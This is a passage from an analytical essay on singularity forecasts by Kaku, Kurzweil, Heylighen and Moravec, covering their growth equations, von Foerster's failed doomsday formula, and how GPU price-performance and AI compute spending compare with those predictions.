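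Kaku still considers the network important. In 2010 he called it the beginning of "a planetary telephone system" and an early sign of a type one civilization, which could harness all the energy of its planet. He expected humanity to reach that stage in about a hundred years, and saw the spread of English, the European Union and international sport as other signs of it. He interpreted terrorism partly as a reaction against the move towards such a civilization, much as Heylighen expected a conservative backlash. Like Heylighen, Kaku foresees a more united humanity, but he expects a society rather than the new kind of organism that Heylighen predicts.

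The comparison with a telephone omits the work that people leave on the web. An ordinary telephone line keeps nothing when a call ends, but Heylighen's stigmergy depends on this stored work, which could make a society better at solving problems even if no mind ever emerges from the network.

Kaku's account of the brain also weakens his case. He agrees with Heylighen that nothing in the brain is in overall charge, so showing that the Internet only carries signals between its users does not prove that the whole has no mind. People who believe in a collective mind still have to provide evidence for one. Kaku's definition of consciousness requires a goal, so that is one thing to look for. A mouse has the goal of finding food, but it is hard to name a goal of the Internet as a whole.

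### Why better messages need not cause an explosion

Kaku can accept a brain-net and deny an intelligence explosion because an explosion needs more than good communication. People would have to use the network to design something that made them better designers, and then repeat the process. In Kaku's examples, people mostly share experiences. Scientists could use a brain-net too, but it would not remove his obstacles, since they could only share what they already understand about the brain.

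He also doubts that people will adopt every technology that becomes possible. According to his "caveman principle", human desires have hardly changed in 100,000 years, and the public may reject inventions that go against them. He told Boyle that this was why offices still used paper and why people had not left the cities to work from home. The second example is less convincing now, because millions of people began working from home in 2020 and many never went back to the office full time.

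Kaku's position is weakest on education. He told Biographile that people might eventually upload whole subjects, such as mathematics and physics, into their minds, and in Big Think's *Michio Kaku* he looked forward to "almost infinite knowledge". He presented uploading as a way to help workers keep up with technology and so reduce inequality. But if a million people could acquire a physicist's training in an afternoon, some of them would work on better computers and brain-nets, which would make it easier to train the next million. This feedback loop would work through ordinary human minds. It might be weak, because knowing a subject is much easier than adding to it, but Kaku's view of the Internet as a mere channel gives no reason to rule it out.

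### Kaku and the chatbots

When Big Think asked Kaku in 2010 whether he believed in the coming singularity, he answered "I don't know". He thought it conceivable that machines would be as smart as people by 2100, but guessed they would probably be as smart as monkeys. In the book a year later, he was slightly more confident about human-level robots, and in 2014 he still compared the best robots to bugs.

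ChatGPT did not change Kaku's mind at first. In August 2023 he told CNN that chatbots were "glorified tape recorders" that spliced together snippets people had put on the web and passed them off as their own (Hetzner, 2023, *Top physicist says chatbots are just ‘glorified tape recorders’*). He also complained that they could not tell truth from falsehood.

The complaint about truth was reasonable, and chatbots still make things up, but the tape recorder is a poor comparison for the models of 2026. A recorder can only play back what someone has recorded, and nobody had recorded the proofs that OpenAI's model found in October. Solving an open problem is a discovery even if the model did it by rearranging known ideas, as mathematicians also do.

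Kaku thought the real revolution would come from quantum computers, the subject of his latest book. He compared the problem to a mouse in a maze. An ordinary computer checks one path after another, whereas a quantum computer, he said, "instantly analyzes all possible trajectories simultaneously". This exaggerates what such a machine can do. Reading out the result gives only one answer, so the program must first make the right answer more likely. To search a million unrelated possibilities, the best quantum method still needs somewhat under a thousand steps, which is a great saving but not instant. Kaku's preference is also odd because his own second obstacle, described in 2011, was that faster hardware would not supply intelligence. In 2023 he was more excited by new hardware than by programs that had learned to use language.

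By December 2025 Kaku sounded more concerned. He discussed AI on Fox News, and the announcement on his official website, *KAKU ON AI “DOUBLE-EDGED SWORD”* (2025), reads "equal parts threat and opportunity". He had already told Biographile in 2014 that all science is a double-edged sword. But in 2010 he had expected machines to become potentially dangerous when they reached the level of monkeys, probably around the end of the century, and now he was discussing AI as a threat that people already had to deal with.

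*KAKU ON DOAC* (2026), posted on Michio Kaku's official website in May, announces his long interview with the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. It lists the theory of everything, life beyond Earth and quantum computing as topics, but not AI. Neither announcement gives a new date for human-level machines. A month later Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Under Kaku's 2014 timetable, robots would still have been less clever than a mouse in 2026.

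## Which kinds of feedback produce a singularity

Kurzweil and Heylighen think knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, but Kaku doubts this will end in an explosion. Equations can show how strong the feedback would have to be to cause one.

Let W stand for the world's useful knowledge and dW/dt for the speed at which it grows. In the simplest models, that speed depends only on how much knowledge there already is, so dW/dt = f(W) for some function f. At level W, gaining a small extra amount dW takes a time of dW/f(W). Adding up all these waiting times gives the time from today's level W₀ to infinity:

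time to infinity = ∫ dW/f(W), taken from W₀ to infinity

If the waits add up to a finite total, W becomes infinite at a definite date. Otherwise, W may grow enormously but stays finite at every date. Chalmers's speed explosion has a finite total because each wait is half as long as the one before.

Many models use a power of W, so that dW/dt = g × W<sup>a</sup>. According to Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, these models produce a singularity if a is greater than 1, but not otherwise. The constant g only changes the date of the singularity.

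Suppose that knowledge starts at 1 and grows at first by 7% a year, so that dW/dt = 0.07 × W<sup>a</sup>.

| Years | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| 50 | 20 | 33 | 74 |
| 100 | 202 | 1,097 | about 169,000 |
| 143 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

When knowledge doubles, its growth becomes 1.87 times as fast in the first column, twice as fast in the second and 2.14 times as fast in the third. After ten years the three results are within about 5% of one another. To tell them apart by then, you would have to measure the world's knowledge to within a few percent, but there is no agreed unit for it.

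### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil gives his equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses V for the computing speed that a given amount of money buys, and starts from two assumptions:

V = c₁W (computers improve in proportion to knowledge)

dW/dt = c₂V (knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The exponent of W is exactly 1, so knowledge grows exponentially as W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

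Kurzweil then adds the resources N that people devote to computing, and assumes that these also grow exponentially, as N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both resources and speed, so dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution is an exponential inside an exponential:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × exp(c₄t))

He fitted a curve of this type to his chart of twentieth-century computers. On that curve, the computing speed that $1,000 buys never becomes infinite, but its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months by 2049.

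Sandberg asks why spending, N, should grow independently of knowledge, W. In Kurzweil's verbal argument, better computing attracts more money, so spending should depend on W. If spending rises with any positive power of W, however small, the total exponent is greater than 1. For example, if spending grew as W<sup>0.1</sup>, the model would fall in the right-hand column of the table.

In Kurzweil's solution, by contrast, resources rise only with the logarithm of knowledge. If knowledge grows from a thousand to a million times W₀, resources double. So the feedback from spending is much weaker in his equations than in his prose, and this weakness keeps his singularity finite.

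### What is a network worth?

Kurzweil also derives the double exponential from the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network of n users has a value proportional to n², since each user can connect to all the others. Kurzweil thinks this is too high because the Internet would not become twice as valuable to him if it doubled in size. He puts the value to each user at log n, which makes the whole network worth n × log n.

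He doesn't derive the logarithm, but it follows from a simple assumption about how much a user's contacts matter to her. If the second most important contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, their total value is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of contacts. A network that grows from a thousand users to a million then becomes about twice as valuable to each user and 2,000 times as valuable in total. By Metcalfe's formula, it would become a million times as valuable.

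Kurzweil then puts knowledge in the place of n and writes

dW/dt = W + W ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm. He prints the solution as W = exp(e<sup>t</sup>), which is a slip. The growth rate of exp(e<sup>t</sup>) is e<sup>t</sup> × exp(e<sup>t</sup>), and this equals W ln W, without the extra W. To solve the full equation, let u = ln W. Then du/dt = 1 + u, so u = Ce<sup>t</sup> − 1 and

W = exp(Ce<sup>t</sup> − 1)

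for some constant C. This is still a double exponential, so the slip does no harm to his argument. With C = 1, knowledge starts at 1 and reaches 5.6, then 595, then about 194 million after one, two and three units of time.

Even this growth only just avoids a singularity. Under dW/dt = W ln W, the time needed to reach size W grows as ln(ln W), which has no upper limit but rises so slowly that it is only 5.4 when W is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity, because dW/dt = W + W(ln W)² has the solution W = exp(tan t), which becomes infinite when t is about 1.57. Metcalfe's formula would give dW/dt = W², which also produces a singularity.

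Kurzweil prefers the logarithm partly because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Those limits give good reason to expect every equation with a singularity to fail eventually. But eventual failure is a poor reason to choose the logarithm now, because, as Sandberg points out, an equation can describe growth accurately for decades and break down only near the end.

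A more basic problem is that neither formula measures intelligence. A woman may value a telephone network because she can call her sister, even if they never solve a problem together. A few hundred mathematicians on a mailing list may add more to knowledge than a hundred million people who share videos. To write a growth equation, Kurzweil would need to know how much faster a network's users make discoveries when one more person joins. He also gives no reason why a formula for subscribers should apply to pieces of knowledge.

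### Moravec's innovations that multiply

Kurzweil calls his assumption that V = c₁W conservative because the effects of independent innovations multiply. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better algorithm doubles it again, the computer is four times as fast. Ten such doublings make it 1,024 times as fast.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec let V = exp(W), where V is computing speed and W is knowledge, so that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing speed. When people work without help from computers, they add knowledge at a steady rate. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary exponential growth, as in Moore's law.

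When computers produce all the new knowledge, dW/dt = V = exp(W). The solution is

W = ln(−1/t) and V = −1/t

with time counted backward from the singularity at t = 0. If the unit is a year, computing speed is 0.1 ten years before the singularity, 1 a year before it and 12 a month before it.

In Moravec's most realistic version, people and computers both do research, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Computing speed is then V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Long before the singularity, this is almost identical to exp(t), because people are still doing nearly all the research. A century of steady exponential growth is no evidence against a later singularity, because Moravec's model predicts such growth in the period before machines take over the research.

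Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effects, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He found that a singularity still occurs under much weaker assumptions, such as V = exp(√W) and even V = W², but not under V = W. He did not solve the cases between V = W and V = W² because the equations were hard to handle. For simple powers of W, the test of waiting times shows that every exponent above 1 gives a singularity.

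Spending has a surprisingly small effect in models of this type. Sandberg gives the equations for Solomonoff's version of the speed explosion, in which money buys artificial computer scientists. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, then faster as the number of scientists rises. At Solomonoff's standard level of spending, the singularity comes in under five years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Less money only delays the singularity because the number of scientists still grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square.

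### Heylighen's borrowed equations

To put numbers on the feedback he expects from a shared medium, Heylighen borrowed a model of world population from the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

N is the number of people and T is the productivity of their technology, which can support bT people. In the first equation, the population grows until it reaches that limit. In the second, technology improves faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on.

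If the population stays close to the limit, then N ≈ bT. Substituting this into the second equation gives

dT/dt = bcT²

The exponent is 2, so growth is hyperbolic, and T = 1/(bc(t* − t)), where t* is the date of the singularity. (In the exact solution the population stays a constant percentage below the limit, which changes the constant but not the shape.)

Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, explain where the square comes from, building on work by the economist Michael Kremer. For the population to grow from 10 million to 100 million, technology must become about ten times as productive. There are then ten times as many potential inventors, each improving on ten times as much technology, so technology advances a hundred times as fast.

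The model requires ideas to spread. Tasmania had about 4,000 people before Europeans arrived, and for thousands of years its people neither contributed to inventions elsewhere nor benefited from them. Korotayev and Malkov therefore apply the model to the connected societies of North Africa and Eurasia, where crops, the wheel and ironworking passed from one people to another. In this model, connection itself speeds up progress, as Heylighen's argument requires.

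### A close fit with an uncertain date

The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when a quantity rises sharply at the end of a long period, most of the variation comes from the last few points, and many different curves can match those. Korotayev and Malkov fitted two kinds of hyperbola to data for the years 1 to 1973, one with t* − t in the denominator and one with (t* − t)².

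| Data | Denominator | Variation explained | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | t* − t | 99.91% | 2014 |
| World population | (t* − t)² | 99.63% | 2065 |
| World economic output | t* − t | 99.56% | 1987 |
| World economic output | (t* − t)² | 99.86% | 2005 |

The two population curves are almost equally good by this measure, but their dates are 51 years apart. The best curve for economic output becomes infinite on July 23, 2005.

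None of these fits tests technology directly. Korotayev and Malkov note that there are no long-run data on T, so the successful predictions are about population and output. Heylighen's forecast, however, is about innovation.

The feedback through population then failed. For most of history, people who produced more than they needed to live on had more surviving children. Once average output per person passed roughly $3,000 a year in 1990 dollars, this relationship disappeared and then reversed. Death rates could not fall much further, and people with more education and access to contraception had fewer children.

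Heylighen accepts that population growth stopped following the curve after 1962, but he argues that the feedback continued in another form. Parents invest more in each child, people become healthier and better educated, and each person can contribute more inventions. He calls this growth in "human potential" and admits that it may be hard to quantify.

His suggestion can be written as dT/dt = cNHT, where H is the potential of an average person and N is now roughly constant. If H grows in proportion to technology, the exponent of T is 2 again. If H grows only as T<sup>0.1</sup>, the exponent is 1.1, which still produces a singularity. But if H levels off, technology grows only exponentially. People can spend only so many years in school and so many hours a day thinking, so H would probably level off without help from machines.

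Machines could also replace the missing inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth canceled von Foerster's singularity by breaking the link between technology and the number of researchers. AI might restore the link by letting money buy machines that do research. This would make Heylighen's hyperbola more plausible, but AI, which he does not expect to explode by itself, would then drive the network's growth.

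### Where 2040 comes from

In his abstract, Heylighen presents 2040 as an extrapolation of the hyperbolic model, but he never fits that model to data on innovation. He lists dates from four sources: 2005 to 2030 from Vinge, 2026 from von Foerster, 2045 from Kurzweil, and 2052, give or take ten years, from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who studied population, economic and financial data. He summarizes these as 2040, "give or take a decade or two".

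Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence, von Foerster an infinite population, and Kurzweil fast but finite growth. Because these are different predictions, agreement among them would be weak evidence even if their dates were closer together. Heylighen considers the date much less reliable and less important than the change in organization he expects.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to the milestones of evolution and history that Modis had collected and Kurzweil had charted, and concluded that Kurzweil was mistaken to call the pattern exponential. In the fitted curve, the number of major changes per year is close to 2/(2029 − year), which is about one per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gives a singularity in 2027.

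Modis's worry about memory could explain the agreement. If someone chooses the same number of events from between 10 and 100 years ago, between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, the frequency of those events will automatically follow a hyperbola that becomes infinite at about the time of writing. Modis published his list in 2002 and Panov presented his in 2003, so both singularities fall only about 25 years later.

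Korotayev expects change to slow down after the predicted singularity date, not explode, because population growth began to slow decades before its own predicted singularity. This inference is reasonable if progress still depends on the number of people, but weak if machines can do the inventing.

### Doomsday, checked

Von Foerster's forecast is the only one of these that has reached its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gave the formula

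N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

where t is the year. Their explanation for such fast growth was communication. Animals that cannot coordinate compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. People who can communicate form coalitions, and in the extreme case all of humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population is then better at surviving, and grows faster for that reason.

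The table compares their formula with estimates of the actual population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |

The world population was about 8.3 billion by autumn 2026 (DeGeurin, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). Population growth now looks like an S-curve. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, 2024). *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) gives an 80% probability of a peak before 2100, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

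The forecast failed because people started having smaller families, and the exponent in dN/dt no longer applied. Better data would not have helped. The exponent was already estimated at about 2.01, with a margin of error of about 0.01, and the predicted date would have grown more precise over the previous thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

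Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this possibility. That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to control population by reducing the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant the forecast as a joke with a serious purpose. According to Rocha, von Foerster's larger point was that past data are a poor guide to systems that can adapt and regulate themselves.

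The same caution applies to knowledge. Even if researchers found that the exponent for AI progress was well above 1, it would have to stay above 1 to produce a singularity. It might not, because governments might restrict the technology or problems might become harder faster than machines improve.

### What finite resources change

All of these models must fail before anything becomes infinite. Expansion into space would not prevent this, because nothing travels faster than light, so the volume people can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Sandberg also cites a physical limit on information, around 10<sup>43</sup> bits for an object of one kilogram and one meter. This rules out infinite knowledge but still allows an enormous amount.

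Shortages could stop growth much sooner. In a model of cities that Sandberg describes, larger populations produce more wealth and innovation per person, so the exponent is above 1 and growth heads toward a singularity. Its creators expect resources to run out first, after which the city shrinks unless an innovation removes the limit. Each round of growth is faster than the last, so innovations have to come at shorter and shorter intervals. The new paradigms in Kurzweil's chain would have to do the same if growth became faster than exponential.

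The exponent still matters when there is a ceiling. In the earlier example of 7% growth, we can add a ceiling K of one million by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − W/K), as in an S-curve. Knowledge then reaches half the ceiling after about 107 years with an exponent of 1.1, 197 years with an exponent of 1, and 422 years with an exponent of 0.9. No curve becomes infinite, but a difference of 0.2 in the exponent, which nobody has measured, changes the time from about one century to more than four.

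## How computing power grew against the forecasts

Anyone can check a hardware forecast against the prices and speeds of actual computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil halved his estimate for the human brain to 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second but still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. Kaku forecast that growth in computing power would slow or stop around 2020 to 2025.

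Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was too high by a factor of 6 to 200, depending on what counts as a calculation. Kaku's dates fit individual chips but not total computing power, which grew very fast partly because companies spent far more on it.

### What $1,000 bought in 2023

NVIDIA's fastest consumer product in 2023 was the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, according to CG Channel's *Nvidia unveils new GeForce RTX 4090 and 4080 GPUs*. It has 16,384 small processors, or cores, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. At 2.52 billion ticks per second, the card can do 82.6 trillion operations per second, or about 52 trillion for each $1,000, compared with Kurzweil's target of 10,000 trillion.

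That figure is for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but the circuit that multiplies it is much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. The card also has "tensor cores", which are built for multiplying tables of numbers, and their speed doubles each time the numbers are made half as long.

The table uses NVIDIA's published peak speeds for the 4090 and the RTX 5080. The 5080 came out in January 2025 at $999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*.

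| What counts as a calculation | RTX 4090, trillions per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10<sup>16</sup> | RTX 5080, trillions per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10<sup>16</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operation | 52 | 194 times | 56 | 177 times |
| 16-bit tensor operation | 207 | 48 times | 225 | 44 times |
| 8-bit tensor operation | 413 | 24 times | 451 | 22 times |
| 4-bit tensor operation | 826 | 12 times | 901 | 11 times |
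| 4-bit, including skipped zeros | 1,653 | 6 times | 1,803 | 5.5 times |

The last row overstates the cards' performance. Its figures apply only when at least two of every four numbers are zero, and they include the multiplications that the chip skips.

The rows for short numbers are closest to what Kurzweil had in mind. In 2001 he assumed that computers would mostly do neural-network calculations, which would be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Using short numbers also has some biological support. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that connections between neurons in part of a rat's brain come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which a computer could store in 4.7 bits. This suggests a shortfall of between 12 and 24 times.

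Two corrections to the comparison roughly cancel out. Kurzweil's chart used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2005 was worth about $1,560 in 2023, so adjusting for inflation increases the computing power his budget buys. But chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, whereas he counted each use of a connection as one calculation, so converting their figures to his measure halves them. All the figures leave out the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer.

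Kurzweil's curve reaches the 4090's 4-bit figure in mid-2019 and its 32-bit figure in late 2015, so his forecast was three to seven years too early. Because the curve rises about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, a 12-fold or even 24-fold shortfall is not a bad result for such a long forecast.

The growth rate is a bigger problem for him. His curve rises nearly fivefold from the start of 2023 to the start of 2025, but the 5080 gives only 9% more speed per dollar than the 4090. By 2023 the curve doubles every 11 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, found in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled only every 1.7 years since 2023 (margin of error 1.4 to 2.3 years). It had earlier found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics chips in general.

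Computing has kept growing exponentially, but Kurzweil's law requires the doubling times to shrink, and they are now longer than the one year he gave in 2001. With slower doubling, an underestimate of the computing needed also delays his forecasts longer. If the brain needs a hundred times more computing than he estimated, that adds about 11 years at the present rate, compared with about seven at a doubling time of one year.

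Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends on a less demanding figure. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument for 2045, which starts from the forecast that $1,000 will buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the 5080's 4-bit speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second around 2031 and 10<sup>17</sup> around 2036. That is a few years late, a modest delay for a forecast of 2045.

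### Smaller transistors, then bigger chips

Moore's law held past 2019, the year Kurzweil had said it would end, at least in graphics cards. The number of transistors in NVIDIA's leading consumer chip quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, the rate the law predicts, but growth then almost stalled.

| Card | Year | Transistors (billions) | Transistors per square millimeter (millions) | Clock speed (billions of ticks per second) | Power (watts) | 32-bit operations per second (trillions) |
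|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 18.6 | 25 | 1.6 | 260 | 14 |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 28.3 | 45 | 1.7 | 350 | 36 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 76.3 | 125 | 2.5 | 450 | 83 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 92.2 | 123 | 2.4 | 575 | 105 |

NVIDIA used the same manufacturing process for the 4090 and the 5090, so the transistors did not shrink. It made the chip 23% larger and added 33% more cores. The 5090 is 27% faster than the 4090, uses 28% more power and cost 25% more at launch. A buyer in 2025 therefore got almost the same 32-bit speed per dollar, and per watt, as a buyer in 2022.

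Advertised speeds can exaggerate the gain from one graphics card to the next. The advertised speed of Nvidia's 5090, 3,352 trillion operations per second, is two and a half times the 4090's 8-bit speed, but it is for 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compared the two cards at equal precision and found a gain of only 27%.

Growth in clock speeds had slowed much earlier. Until about 2005, a smaller transistor also needed less power, so engineers could make it switch faster without overheating the chip. After that, they could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current. Ordinary processors ran at more than 3 billion ticks per second by then, and the fastest now run at about 6 billion.

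Kaku's prediction of a Christmas with no faster gadgets nearly came true for graphics cards between 2022 and 2025, if speed is measured per dollar. He also told Big Think in 2010 that the "post-silicon era" was 10 to 15 years away, but the main chips of 2026 are still silicon. *Michio Kaku on the Collapse of Moore's Law* (Danaylov, 2012) summarizes a video in which he said that silicon would be finished once manufacturers reached 5 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Manufacturers now sell chips labeled "3 nanometer", but these labels no longer measure any part of the transistor, and neighboring transistors are still tens of nanometers apart, so the chips do not prove him wrong about the physics. He made his best forecast in the same video, betting that "we will tweak" Moore's law as it slowed over the next ten years.

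### What replaced faster switching

The most important change was doing many calculations at once. A neural network multiplies large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate many entries in the result at the same time because none depends on the others. Each of NVIDIA's first tensor cores, introduced in 2017, could do 64 multiplications and additions per clock tick (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

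Del Sozzo and colleagues studied NVIDIA's data-center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed per chip doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. Chip prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed per chip.

They criticize "Huang's law", a popular estimate of progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, because it compares older chips using 16-bit numbers with newer ones using 4-bit numbers. This makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found. Engineers can also halve the length of the numbers only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1.

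Kurzweil was right that engineers would find a way past the limits of faster switching, but he expected them to do it with three-dimensional circuits. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but most of the transistors that do the calculating still lie in a single layer. Whether parallel chips count as his sixth paradigm depends on how "paradigm" is defined. Most of his first five paradigms were different kinds of switch, and a graphics chip uses the same kind as the personal computer he owned in 2001. But he used the word for any method of improving a technology, and that includes massively parallel computing.

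Progress has been less smooth than his chart suggests. Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as companies switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The slowdown resembles the slow periods between S-curves that Modis described, although it was short.

Better algorithms reduce the computing a task needs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 a year. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 left out better algorithms because it compared hardware with a fixed estimate of the brain's computing power, so its failure is weak evidence about how soon AI can match people.

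### Cheaper computing and more spending

The amount of computing used for AI has grown much faster than the amount a dollar buys.

| Quantity, as estimated by Epoch AI | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance of AI chips per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
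| Computing used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training leading models | 3.5 times |

Higher spending explains most of the difference. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose fivefold after adjusting for inflation, from about $39 billion in 2023 to $196 billion in 2025. Each dollar also bought about 2.35 times as much computing, so companies bought about 12 times as much. The computing used for training grows fivefold each year, with spending accounting for a factor of 3.5 and everything else for 1.4. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes the growth mainly to larger supercomputers, which now contain more than 100,000 AI chips and cost billions of dollars.

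Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast did better, also because of money. In 2001 he expected a supercomputer to match his estimate of the brain's computing speed by 2010. Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached that speed in 2012 with 64-bit numbers. It was only two years late because a government laboratory could buy more than 1.5 million cores. The first human-level AI could likewise run on one huge, expensive machine, but Kurzweil's merger requires computing cheap enough for everyone to have a large extension of their own brain. Slow growth in performance per dollar therefore matters more for the merger.

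Spending cannot keep growing like this. If it rose fivefold every two years, AI chips would cost more than the world's present economic output by 2033. Some companies are already spending nearly as much as their income can cover. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

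Kurzweil could fairly reply that his law predicts growing budgets. But once AI takes a large share of the economy, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the economy does. The feedback from spending would then slow unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

The figures also matter for Heylighen, because ephemeralization covers the 2.35-fold gain per dollar but not the fivefold rise in spending.

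### Electricity, memory and packaging

Larger data centers need more electricity as well as more money. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reports that all the AI chips sold need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold each year, so more efficient chips contributed a factor of only about 1.33 a year.

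The International Energy Agency expects the electricity use of all data centers to rise from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Enlit World and Asianet Newsable reported in 2026. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, or an average of 44 gigawatts.

That would not be enough to sustain the present growth in computing. Five more years of growth at 2.5 times a year would multiply AI computing by about 100. With OpenAI's gains in efficiency, the chips would need 23 times as much power, or about 230 gigawatts, nearly half the average electricity use of the United States. Even if efficiency improved by 55% a year, as Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for 16-bit speed and power imply, the chips would need about 110 gigawatts. Either growth in computing will slow before 2030, or chips will become efficient much faster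 than they have so far, or the agency's projection is far too low. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the trends in training will probably continue through 2030. Training could keep growing faster than total computing for a while by taking a larger share of it.

Connecting to the grid is another bottleneck. Companies can build a gigawatt data center in about two years, but new power lines often take longer. The International Energy Agency warns that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and that not all will be built.

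The agency also lists shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the process of joining several pieces of silicon into one processor. Packaging has become important because the machines that print circuits can cover only about 858 square millimeters at a time. The 5090's chip already takes up 750 square millimeters, so NVIDIA builds its largest data-center processors from two pieces.

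Memory has improved more slowly than processors. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, its size and speed doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, in a decade processors become about 127 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic but memory only about 8 times as fast, so processors spend more time waiting for data. Companies have recently made progress on this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

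More factories and power stations could relieve all these shortages, but they take years to build. Even if an AI designed a much better chip in an afternoon, somebody would still have to manufacture, package and power it before the AI could use it to design the next one.

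## Does connecting people and machines make them more intelligent?

Faster chips give a network more computing power, but Heylighen's argument also requires the connections themselves to add intelligence. Researchers have tested this on small groups of people, people with AI assistants and teams of AI agents. The results depend heavily on the comparison, because a group can do better than its average member but worse than its best one. Even a group that beats its best member may gain only once from working together, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each gain to lead to more.

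### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

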